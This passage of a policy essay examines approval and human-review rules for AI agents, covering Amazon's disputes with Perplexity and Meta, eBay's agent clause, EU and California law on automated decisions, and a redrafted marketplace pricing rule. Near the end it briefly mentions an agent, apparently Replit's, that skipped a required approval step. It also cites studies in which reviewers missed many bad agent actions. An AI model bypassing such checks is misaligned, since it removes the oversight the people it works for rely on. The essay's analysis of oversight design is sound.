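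Perplexity's main argument is that the customer's request for the purchase should be enough. According to Law360's *Court Stays Perplexity AI Agent Injunction After 9th Circuit Order* (2026), its opening brief maintained that the agent acts no differently from a person visiting Amazon with a browser. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, supported Perplexity in court with Mozilla, the research group EleutherAI and others in *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026). EFF later argued that large companies too often use the CFAA to bully newcomers who offer helpful tools.

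Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps and online travel agencies, which it says operate openly and respect a restaurant's or airline's decision not to take part. The comparison is fair if Comet is a business between the shopper and Amazon. If Comet is more like the shopper's own phone, Amazon's position is odder, since restaurants don't usually choose which phone a customer orders with. An agent resembles both, because it runs at the customer's request but takes its instructions from a company.

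Amazon's specific reasons don't all bear equally on the customer's consent.

Amazon says Comet makes shopping worse. The agent might overlook a cheaper lamp or faster delivery. Most of that loss falls on the shopper, who can check the order and decide whether it is good enough. Amazon would still have to deal with returns and complaints, but showing the shopper the price and delivery date before she pays seems a better remedy than banning the agent.

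Her consent is less complete on security. She may accept the risk that an agent leaks her password, but she can't accept a loss on someone else's behalf, such as a merchant's loss on a fraudulent order it has already shipped. She may also not know what she has agreed to share. In a proposed class action filed on November 27, two Comet users allege that the browser kept sending Perplexity the full address of each page they visited after they had switched off access to their browsing history. IBTimes UK's *Perplexity Sued for Allegedly Tracking Users' Website Visits* stresses that no court has ruled on the claim. Whatever the outcome, a user who approves buying a lamp for $28 hasn't thereby approved such a transfer.

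Perhaps Amazon's best argument is that programs should identify themselves. If 300 wrong orders arrive in a week and all come from one faulty program, Amazon can find the fault quickly only if the program identifies itself. Checks by individual shoppers don't provide that information.

But Amazon could also use the label to block every agent that carries it. A developer who expects this has a reason not to identify their agent, which gives the site a reason to distrust the agent. More developers would comply with a platform's identification requirement if the platform promised access to agents that meet stated conditions.

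Advertising is the most plainly commercial reason. If advertisers pay only for human attention, Amazon bears the cost of detecting agents' visits and leaving them off the bill. It could also lose revenue, and SiliconANGLE suggested that tens of billions of dollars in advertising might be central to the dispute. Perplexity said in its response to the lawsuit that agents "don't have eyeballs to see the pervasive advertising" (The Indian Express, *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*). The missing ads may be welcome to shoppers but not to small brands that rely on advertising to reach new customers.

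### Buy for Me and the merchant's approval

Amazon has been on the other side of this argument. In 2025, it began testing Buy for Me, a feature that shows shoppers products from other companies' websites. When the shopper confirms a purchase in Amazon's app, Amazon's software places the order on the merchant's site.

The shopper had therefore approved the purchase. But merchants complained that they had never agreed to have their products listed, and some received orders for goods they no longer sold. Suppose a stationery shop stopped selling a notebook in the spring and receives an order for it in the autumn. The shopper read the description and approved the price, but she couldn't tell from the listing that the notebook was no longer available. The shop has to cancel the order, refund her and explain what happened to someone who thought she was buying through Amazon.

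Amazon replied that the feature brings businesses new customers and that they can opt out. Digital Trends' *Amazon just kicked Meta’s AI shopper out of the digital mall* reports that Amazon also says the feature identifies itself to the sites it visits. The opt-out and the self-identification both distinguish the feature from Comet. Amazon says the feature leaves when a merchant refuses, whereas Perplexity continued after Amazon had repeatedly refused.

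An opt-out still treats silence as agreement. That works for merchants who know they are listed, but others may first find out when they get an order they can't fill. Some merchants will be pleased with the extra sales, and asking each one first would keep out many who would have agreed but never got round to answering. Under an opt-out, merchants have to discover the program and leave it, instead of Amazon having to persuade them to join.

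Amazon wants the stricter default for its own store. It complained, among other things, that Meta hadn't sought permission before sending its agent Muse to Amazon. The merchants made much the same complaint about Buy for Me. Amazon could defend the difference by pointing out that Muse enters customers' private accounts, but that wouldn't explain why a small shop should have to find out for itself that it is on Amazon.

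Neither default would prevent the order for the discontinued notebook, since a shop that has agreed to take part can also run out of stock. A check with the shop's own system just before payment would help. If the shop has to confirm the item and price, as it does when it signs an order under AP2's payment mandates, it approves each sale without anyone having to read the order.

### The block on Muse

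Meta launched Muse on September 8, 2026, and Amazon blocked it on September 20, after asking Meta to leave Amazon out of the service (Bishop, 2026, *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*). Muse had more built-in human approval than many agents. Digital Trends reports that, according to Meta, Muse asks users to confirm sensitive actions, and a second program called Sentinel must approve anything Muse sends online. Muse pays with a single-use card number, which limits the damage if someone steals the number.

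None of this supplied Amazon's permission, and Amazon can't learn from a user's confirmation which program is visiting or what happens to her password.

The two companies' accounts of passwords may be compatible, since Meta could keep a password that the model never sees. Amazon says that Muse appears to capture and store customers' login details. Engadget's *Amazon bars Meta's Muse AI from shopping on its site* quotes Meta as saying that credentials go into secure storage "so Muse can use them without seeing them". An outside inspection would be more useful than either company's description, because it could establish who can open that storage and how long the details stay there.

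Muse also runs in a virtual machine, a simulated computer inside a larger one. If that machine contacts Amazon from Meta's servers, Meta couldn't simply rely on Perplexity's defence. Amazon declined to comment on possible legal action and said it was in direct discussions with Meta.

### Safety or self-interest?

Three days after the block, Amazon announced the plugin that opened its seller tools to outside agents, including Anthropic's Claude. Amazon has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, but the contrast with Muse is weaker evidence of favouritism than it first appears. Amazon built the plugin and can monitor it, and the plugin works in a seller's account, whereas Muse used the public shopping site without identifying itself. A better comparison would be between Muse and another company's shopping agent.

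Amazon seems to treat those alike. TechCentral.ie's *Amazon blocks shoppers who use Meta’s latest AI agent* reports that the company allows no outside agents to shop in its store, and according to the headline of TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026), it plans to block Google's and OpenAI's too. A general ban doesn't single out Meta, but it leaves Amazon's own assistant without competition on the site. In May 2026, Amazon made that assistant, Alexa for Shopping, part of its search bar by default (Bloomberg, 2026, *Amazon Puts Alexa Inside the Shopping Search Bar in AI Push*). Perplexity told the Ninth Circuit that Amazon wanted to stifle competition and promote its own AI tools (Atkins, 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*).

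eBay does choose among outside agents. Its agreement lets in software that has its permission, and its instructions for the shopping cart exempt only Google's shopping bot. There are respectable reasons to begin with one partner. eBay knows whom to call when something breaks, and can agree on limits and test the connection. Google also sends shoppers to eBay, which gives eBay a commercial reason to be accommodating. The exemption by itself doesn't reveal which reason mattered more.

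Some evidence would help to tell the motives apart.

| What to look at | Points towards safety | Points towards commercial advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions for access | The platform publishes them and applies them to its own agents | It picks partners privately and gives no reasons |
| Response to a repair | An agent gets in once its developer fixes the stated fault | The platform finds a new objection |
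| Scope of the block | It covers the actions that caused trouble | It also stops harmless price comparison |
| Records of harm | Outside agents cause more wrong orders or stolen accounts | Their record is no worse, or nobody has checked |
| Price of permission | Security tests and a named contact | Fees, compulsory ads or a ban on showing rivals' prices |

The records would be especially useful for comparing outside agents with a marketplace's own. Suppose a marketplace compares 10,000 orders from outside agents with 10,000 similar orders from its own. If 60 of the first group and 55 of the second go to the wrong address, the difference could easily be chance, and safety is a poor reason to ban only the outside agents. If the figures are 300 and 55, the marketplace has a serious argument for the ban. Amazon presumably holds data of this kind on Buy for Me, but the Ninth Circuit found little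 evidence behind its security claims about Comet. That finding reflects what Amazon had presented so far and doesn't establish that Comet is safe.

The easiest way to test Amazon's stated concerns about Muse would be to address them and see how Amazon responds. Meta can notify Amazon, make the agent identify itself and change how it handles passwords. If Amazon then let Muse in, its concerns would look sincere, but if it still refused, security couldn't be the whole explanation. Amazon has all along made the broader claim that outside services should respect its decision whether to take part. That claim is about who controls the store, so it would apply even to a perfectly safe agent.

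Commercial motives don't make a safety concern false. A stadium that bans glass bottles prevents injuries and also sells more of its own drinks. Whether it allows plastic bottles is some evidence of how much each motive matters, but broken glass is dangerous either way. Likewise, Amazon's advertising revenue has no bearing on whether Meta stores passwords safely.

A drafter can make these motives easier to separate by giving each approval its own clause. When an agent places an order, the customer could approve the item and total price, or set limits beforehand. The merchant's system could confirm the stock and price before payment. The platform could require agents to identify themselves and pass a published security test. It would admit any agent that does both, including its rivals' agents, and give written reasons within 30 days when it refuses one. Its own shopping agent would have to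 take the same test. A platform that wants no outside agents can write a plain ban, but it shouldn't present it as a requirement for human review.

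## Testing whether a rule is too broad

Someone judging an approval rule can put six questions to it.

1. What harm should the rule prevent?
2. How many harmless actions does it stop?
3. Which harmful actions does it miss?
4. Would a milder control do as well?
5. Who bears the cost, and can small firms afford it?
6. Can firms obtain exceptions, and will the rule change as systems improve?

The answer to the first question has to be specific enough that cases can be counted. "Safety" is too vague, but a marketplace can search its records for cases where "buyers lose orders because a price was wrong."

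A rule is too broad if it stops many actions that could hardly have done harm even if they were wrong. Harmless outcomes alone don't show that a rule is too broad, because nearly everything a check stops turns out to be harmless. Almost no bags at an airport contain a weapon, and that doesn't make the X-ray overbroad. Similarly, stopping a correct markdown on 300 lamps doesn't show that a rule is too broad, because a mistake in that markdown could cost thousands of dollars. Stopping many markdowns like one on 20 phone cases at $4 does, because they could hardly do harm even if they were wrong.

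A drafter can estimate how many mistakes and how many harmless actions a rule would stop by applying it to old records before it takes effect. Suppose a shop made 30,000 price changes last month, ten of them costly mistakes, and the draft rule would have stopped 400. If 300 of those involved less than $50 of stock, and the other 100 included eight of the ten mistakes, the drafter can exempt changes involving less than $50 of stock and still catch all eight. The rule would have missed the other two mistakes, and somebody should find out why.

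### What European law requires of the person

Legislators have faced the same problem with automated decisions about people. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, that a law authorizes, or to which the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

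Article 22 doesn't apply to setting the price of a lamp, because that isn't a decision about a person. It might well apply if a marketplace's software closes a sole trader's account and ends her income. The marketplace could argue that its contract with her made the automated decision necessary, but she could then insist that a person review her case.

The word "solely" excludes software that merely helps someone decide, but it also makes the rule easy to evade. If an employee clicks "confirm" on 400 account closures a day, the marketplace can say that a human took part in every one. Neither Article 22 nor the Irish Data Protection Commission's plain-language guide, *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, specifies how much involvement is enough. The guide describes processing as automated when it happens without human intervention.

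The UK has since defined the word in its own version of the law, under which a decision is solely automated if there was no "meaningful" human involvement (Mishcon de Reya, *Art. 22A GDPR Automated processing and significant decisions*). That definition should cover the employee's 400 closures, although a court may still have to decide what "meaningful" means.

The EU's text may change too. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the European Commission proposed turning the right in Article 22 into a list of permitted uses. The proposal would also have allowed automated decisions that a contract requires, even where a person could have made them. In March, *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, reported that a draft compromise among the member states appeared to drop the changes to Article 22's structure. Anyone relying on Article 22 should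 check how that negotiation ended.

The EU's AI Act approaches the reviewer from the other side, through the design of the system. The European Commission's *Article 14*, which reproduces the act's provision on human oversight, covers only systems that the act classes as high-risk. Their makers must enable the people who oversee them to do five things:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults
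- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely

Article 14 of the EU AI Act mostly requires human supervision with the power to interrupt the system, and the measures must suit the system's risk, its autonomy and the setting. It requires approval only when a system identifies someone from a distance by biometric data such as their face. Nobody may act on the match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive the second check for police, migration, border and asylum work if it considers the requirement disproportionate.

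Human review can become a formality, which defeats the purpose of Article 14, even when everyone meets its design requirements. An employee may have the training, the warning about automation bias and the stop button, and still accept every recommendation because 400 arrive each day. The employer sets that workload, and the maker's warnings don't reduce it. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis of this provision, finds that its focus on the system's maker doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias, and that the duty to make people aware of the bias would be hard to enforce.

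These requirements do not yet apply to most of the systems they were written for. The Future of Privacy Forum (2026) reports that legislators delayed the start date for high-risk systems in listed fields from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists employment, education and access to essential services among those fields, and gives a start date of August 2, 2028 for systems built into regulated products. An agent that reprices lamps doesn't obviously fall into either group.

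### California's first attempt

California's dispute over automated firing is unusually helpful to anyone drafting a similar rule because the same senator, Jerry McNerney, wrote two versions. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first as too broad and signed the second a year later.

The first, SB 7, covered "automated decision systems", which included any software whose score, classification or recommendation helps someone make a decision that materially affects people. An employer couldn't rely solely on such a system to discipline, fire or deactivate a worker. Deactivating a driver or courier means cutting them off from the app that supplies their work. If the employer relied primarily on the system, a person had to review its output and any other relevant information.

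The bill went well beyond that. Employers had to give workers written notice before using such software for almost any decision about pay, schedules, tasks or performance. They had to keep a list of all the systems they used, and they couldn't make customer ratings the only or main input.

The California Federation of Labor Unions, which sponsored the bill, argued that human oversight would protect workers from automated discrimination and "robo-bosses". Its opponents included dozens of chambers of commerce, the state's hospital, grocery and retail associations, and Uber. CalChamber (2025), the state chamber of commerce, requested a veto, objecting that the bill covered employers of every size and regulated even low-risk uses. State senator Choi (2025) warned that the bill would cover spreadsheets and basic data analysis.

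Choi's warning was partly right. The definition exempted calculators, databases and other compilations of data, so it probably didn't cover a spreadsheet that only lists shifts. A spreadsheet with a formula that ranks employees by lateness would be harder to exclude, because it produces a score that someone may use.

Newsom vetoed SB 7 on October 13, 2025. In his veto message, reprinted in the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *Senate Third Reading Packet* (2026), he objected that the bill imposed "unfocused notification requirements on any business using even the most innocuous tools". He also said it restricted useful practices, such as using customer ratings to reward good employees, when it should have addressed unfair uses of them. Finally, he said the state should first see how well the California privacy agency's forthcoming rules worked, since they partly covered firing and discipline.

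The governor said he shared McNerney's concern about firing decisions, and he didn't call human review of them overbroad. His examples of excess were the notice requirements and the ban on ratings. Someone who read only the headline of Elletson (2025), *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*, could easily miss that distinction. McNerney told Elletson that he would return in 2026 with a bill that kept people involved in the decisions "without undue burdens on businesses".

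### The law Newsom signed

McNerney introduced SB 947 in February 2026, and the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) described it as a response to the veto letter. Newsom signed it on September 30, and it takes effect on July 1, 2027. National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026) calls it narrower than the vetoed bill. Comparing that bill with the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) shows where the new law is narrower.

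| | SB 7, vetoed in 2025 | SB 947, signed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it protects | Employees and independent contractors | Employees |
| Decisions that need human review | Discipline, firing and deactivation | Discipline and firing |
| What the reviewer does | Reviews the output and compiles other relevant information, if any | Corroborates the decision from the system's own data or from other information |
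| If the reviewer can't confirm the output | The Senate's summary lists no consequence | The employer can't use the output |
| Notice to workers | Before use, for most employment decisions, and again after discipline or firing | After discipline or firing only |
| Customer ratings | Never the only or main input | No such ban |
| Access to data | A copy of the past 12 months of the worker's data | A "meaningful, objective description" of it |
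| Civil penalty | $500 | $500 for each violation |

The review requirement itself changed little. Most of the narrowing came from removing contractors, advance notices and the ban on ratings. SB 947 is stricter in one respect, because an output that the reviewer finds inaccurate, incomplete or misleading can't support the decision.

National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives an example involving timecards. Software reports that an employee is chronically absent. A reviewer checks her file and finds that she was on protected leave, so the employer can't fire her based on the report.

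But the law also lets the reviewer corroborate a decision using the data that produced the output. A hurried reviewer could look at the same timecards, see the same absences and confirm the report. Firing her might still break the laws on leave, but the review would have achieved nothing. An earlier draft, described in an analysis by the California Legislature, would have made this harder by requiring an "independent investigation" whenever software assisted in such a decision. TechRadar's *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) overstates the final law when it reports that people must bring their own evidence.

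An employer could also deny that it relied "primarily" on the software, a word the law doesn't define. SB 947 addresses this by shifting the burden of proof once someone shows that the employer used such a system. The employer then has to prove that it didn't primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules. Unfortunately, the sentence that triggers the shift refers to a "disciplinary or deactivation decision" and leaves out firing. The word "deactivation" looks like a leftover from an earlier version, but an employer's lawyer may well argue that the burden doesn't shift when a worker is fired.

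The labor federation sponsored this bill too. In a statement from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, its president, Lorena Gonzalez, said workplaces can't have humans "fired by AI". McNerney pointed to software that had led to mistaken firings, according to ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’* (2026). Engadget's *California's new law bans companies from relying on AI to fire workers* mentions complaints by Meta employees that biased AI tools used for layoffs had disproportionately picked people who took medical leave. These accounts are reasons to take the harm seriously, but they don't show how common it is.

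Business groups still objected. After the 2025 veto, CalChamber had asked for a "thoughtful, targeted approach". The Business Software Alliance (2026), whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft and Shopify, welcomed some amendments to SB 947 but opposed the bill in August as broad and duplicative. It noted that one firing could fall under several California rules with different definitions and different standards for the human reviewer.

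The privacy agency's rules, which set one of those standards, apply when software replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Having someone click a button doesn't count as human involvement. The reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. An earlier draft also covered software that was only a "key factor" in a human decision. The agency dropped that provision to concentrate on riskier uses and simplify compliance, despite warnings that employers would keep nominal reviewers.

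Reserving lighter treatment for firms that give their reviewers real work is a better way to narrow a rule than relying on "solely" or "primarily" alone.

### Findings on four rules

eBay's clause is too broad if its purpose is to stop unreviewed orders. It prohibits an agent from fetching ten watch listings, which can't produce a mistaken order, and from preparing an order that the shopper then checks. It also allows unreviewed orders by any agent that has eBay's permission. Requiring a person to accept each order before payment would fit that purpose far better.

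The finding is less clear if the clause is meant to control access. Identification and usage limits look like milder ways to do most of that, but people outside eBay can't tell whether they would be enough without figures on traffic, fraud or wrong orders. Even for that purpose, the clause seems broader than eBay needs, since its spokesperson described some AI browsing as acceptable.

The clause burdens shoppers who want help and small developers, who may have no contact at eBay to ask. eBay can make exceptions by granting permission, but the clause gives no criteria for doing so and no deadline for an answer. The clause would do better on the last two questions if eBay published criteria and a deadline.

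Amazon's requirement that sellers' agents identify themselves isn't overbroad. It doesn't block any harmless action, takes programmers little work, and helps Amazon trace a faulty program. It doesn't address pricing errors, such as a lamp listed at $2.80, but it isn't meant to.

Amazon's power to make an agent stop is a separate question. The power is proportionate if the agent is damaging accounts, and excessive if Amazon uses it against a harmless rival. Judging it would require a record of when Amazon has used it, what reasons it gave, and whether the seller had time to find another tool. A small seller who depends on one repricing program could be badly hurt by an order to stop using it on the first day of a holiday sale.

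No finding is possible on the Agent Policy without its current text.

The sample rule is too broad, and it also misses serious errors. It doesn't specify what harm it is meant to prevent, so nothing justifies the 25% threshold. A bakery that halves the price of 12 kinds of bread six evenings a week would need 72 approvals a week. The rule would still miss repeated cuts of 24% and a seller's own typing errors.

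The rule burdens small firms most. A large retailer can pay someone to approve prices at night, while the owner of a small shop has to wake up or lose the sale. The rule also has no exceptions and no review date. Price floors and advance authorization could replace many of the approvals.

**California's review requirement isn't too broad as written.** The harm is definite and falls on someone who usually didn't choose the software. The duty to corroborate applies only when software was the main basis for disciplining or firing someone. Most of the burdensome duties depend on one of those two decisions, so the broad definition of a decision system matters less than its critics suggest. The prohibitions that apply to all such systems mainly forbid using them to break existing laws, guess a protected trait such as race, or punish people for using their rights.

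A milder control than requiring a manager's approval before an AI fires someone would be to let the employee appeal afterward. An appeal could be enough for a lost bonus, but an employee who earns $1,000 a week and wins her job back after six weeks has gone without $6,000 in pay. Having a manager spend an hour checking the file before the firing seems worthwhile.

Small employers are not exempt. A restaurant that fires two people a year after software flags them might spend two hours on checks and notices, which is presumably manageable. Working out which of California's overlapping rules apply could be a greater burden. The state also has to pay for enforcement, which the Labor Commissioner expected to cost at least $603,000 in the first year under the vetoed bill, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses. The narrower law may cost less.

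The law's main fault is that it misses too much. It leaves out couriers cut off by an app, and a reviewer can satisfy it by only rereading the same faulty data. It also provides poorly for its own revision. Unions can waive the requirement in a collective agreement that offers other protection, and some aerospace and defence work is exempt. But an employer can't earn an exemption by proving that its system is accurate, and the law sets no date for reconsidering the requirement.

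Newsom's third reason for the 2025 veto is still somewhat persuasive. Businesses don't have to follow the privacy agency's rules on significant decisions until January 1, 2027, so he signed SB 947 before anyone could measure how well those rules work. No one will know whether the new law prevents many wrongful firings until 2028 at the earliest.

### Rewriting the sample rule

The original sample rule requires a person to approve any automated price change of more than 25% within 24 hours. A marketplace could replace it with the following. The numbers are starting points, and each marketplace should test them on its own records.

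1. This rule is for preventing pricing mistakes that make sellers cancel orders or cause them losses they can't recover.
2. A price change must wait for a person's approval if the new price differs by more than 25% from any price the product had in the past seven days, and more than $1,000 is at stake. The amount at stake is the largest such difference multiplied by the number in stock, or by last month's sales if the seller keeps no stock.
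3. A change must also wait if it would bring the shop's total at stake that day above a tenth of its sales in the previous month, or above $1,000 if that is higher. Changes that arrive together count as one.
4. The rule covers changes by people as well as by software.
5. A change may go ahead at once if it restores the last price a person accepted and the product had that price in the past seven days. It may also go ahead if it stays within limits that a person set beforehand, naming the products, the lowest and highest prices, and an end date no more than 90 days away.
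6. Software separate from the agent must hold the change and show the reviewer the old and new prices, the stock and the amount at stake, all from the shop's records. An approval covers only those figures and lapses after 24 hours.
7. A seller may use another safeguard if it stops at least 80 of 100 errors in a free test that the marketplace provides. The marketplace must answer a request within 30 days and give reasons if it refuses.
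8. Every year the marketplace publishes how many changes waited, how many of them reviewers refused, and how many costly errors got through. The rule ends after two years unless the marketplace renews it in light of those figures.

Stating a rule's purpose gives everyone a way to argue about the rest of the rule. If a seller shows that some type of price change has never led to a cancelled order or a serious loss, the marketplace has a reason to exempt that type from approval.

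The double condition in the second clause removes trivial requests, so the $4 phone cases go through. Measuring changes over a week stops the 24% daily cuts on the second day. The clause would not have triggered for the runaway price of *The Making of a Fly*, with one copy in stock, until the tenth day, when the price reached about $1,455. That is slow, but a single overpriced book had hurt nobody by then.

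The shop-wide total stops the $100,000 gadget sale, which the per-product limit would let through. Tying the limit to monthly sales lets it grow with the shop. A dealer who sells $200,000 of goods a month would have a limit of $20,000, so the sale would wait as one batch for a single approval.

If the rule includes changes people make themselves, it also covers a seller who types $2.80. This adds little work, since the seller can approve the change personally after seeing that $11,160 is at stake.

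The two exceptions in the fifth clause help small firms the most. The bakery's owner can authorize half-price bread every evening until the end of the quarter with one approval instead of several hundred. Software that finds the lamps priced at $2.80 can restore the $40 price without asking anyone. A seller who uses a repricing tool can set a range of $15 to $25 for a video game, and the tool can adjust to rivals' prices all night within that range. A cut to a penny would fall outside the range and, if the stock were large, would have to wait for approval.

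Keeping the holding software separate makes it less likely that one fault will both set a bad price and approve it, and it stops an agent from skipping the step as Replit's did. The required figures make careless approval less likely but can't prevent it. A marketplace that wants more assurance could send each seller a few planted errors a year.

Under the 80-in-100 test, a seller can stop using approvals once its automatic check passes, so the rule can loosen as technology improves. The pass mark is higher than what human reviewers achieved in the experiments on supervising agents, where they caught between about 14% and 60% of the bad actions. The marketplace pays for the test so that small shops can take it. The 30-day deadline and the duty to give reasons make it harder for the marketplace to favour its own pricing tool.

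The new version still has weaknesses. If a shop lists ten $40 lamps at 40 cents, only $396 is at stake, so the change can go through and ten buyers may lose their orders. A price that is wrong by 20% may also pass. The rule is also much longer now, but sellers shouldn't have to do the arithmetic, because the marketplace already has the prices and sales and can calculate the amounts itself.

The $1,000 threshold is the least certain part of the rule. Before the rule takes effect, the marketplace should test it on several months of past price changes, once at $1,000 and once at $500. If the lower threshold would have caught many more costly mistakes, the extra approvals may be worth the trouble. If it would only have stopped more harmless price changes, such as those on phone cases, $1,000 is low enough.
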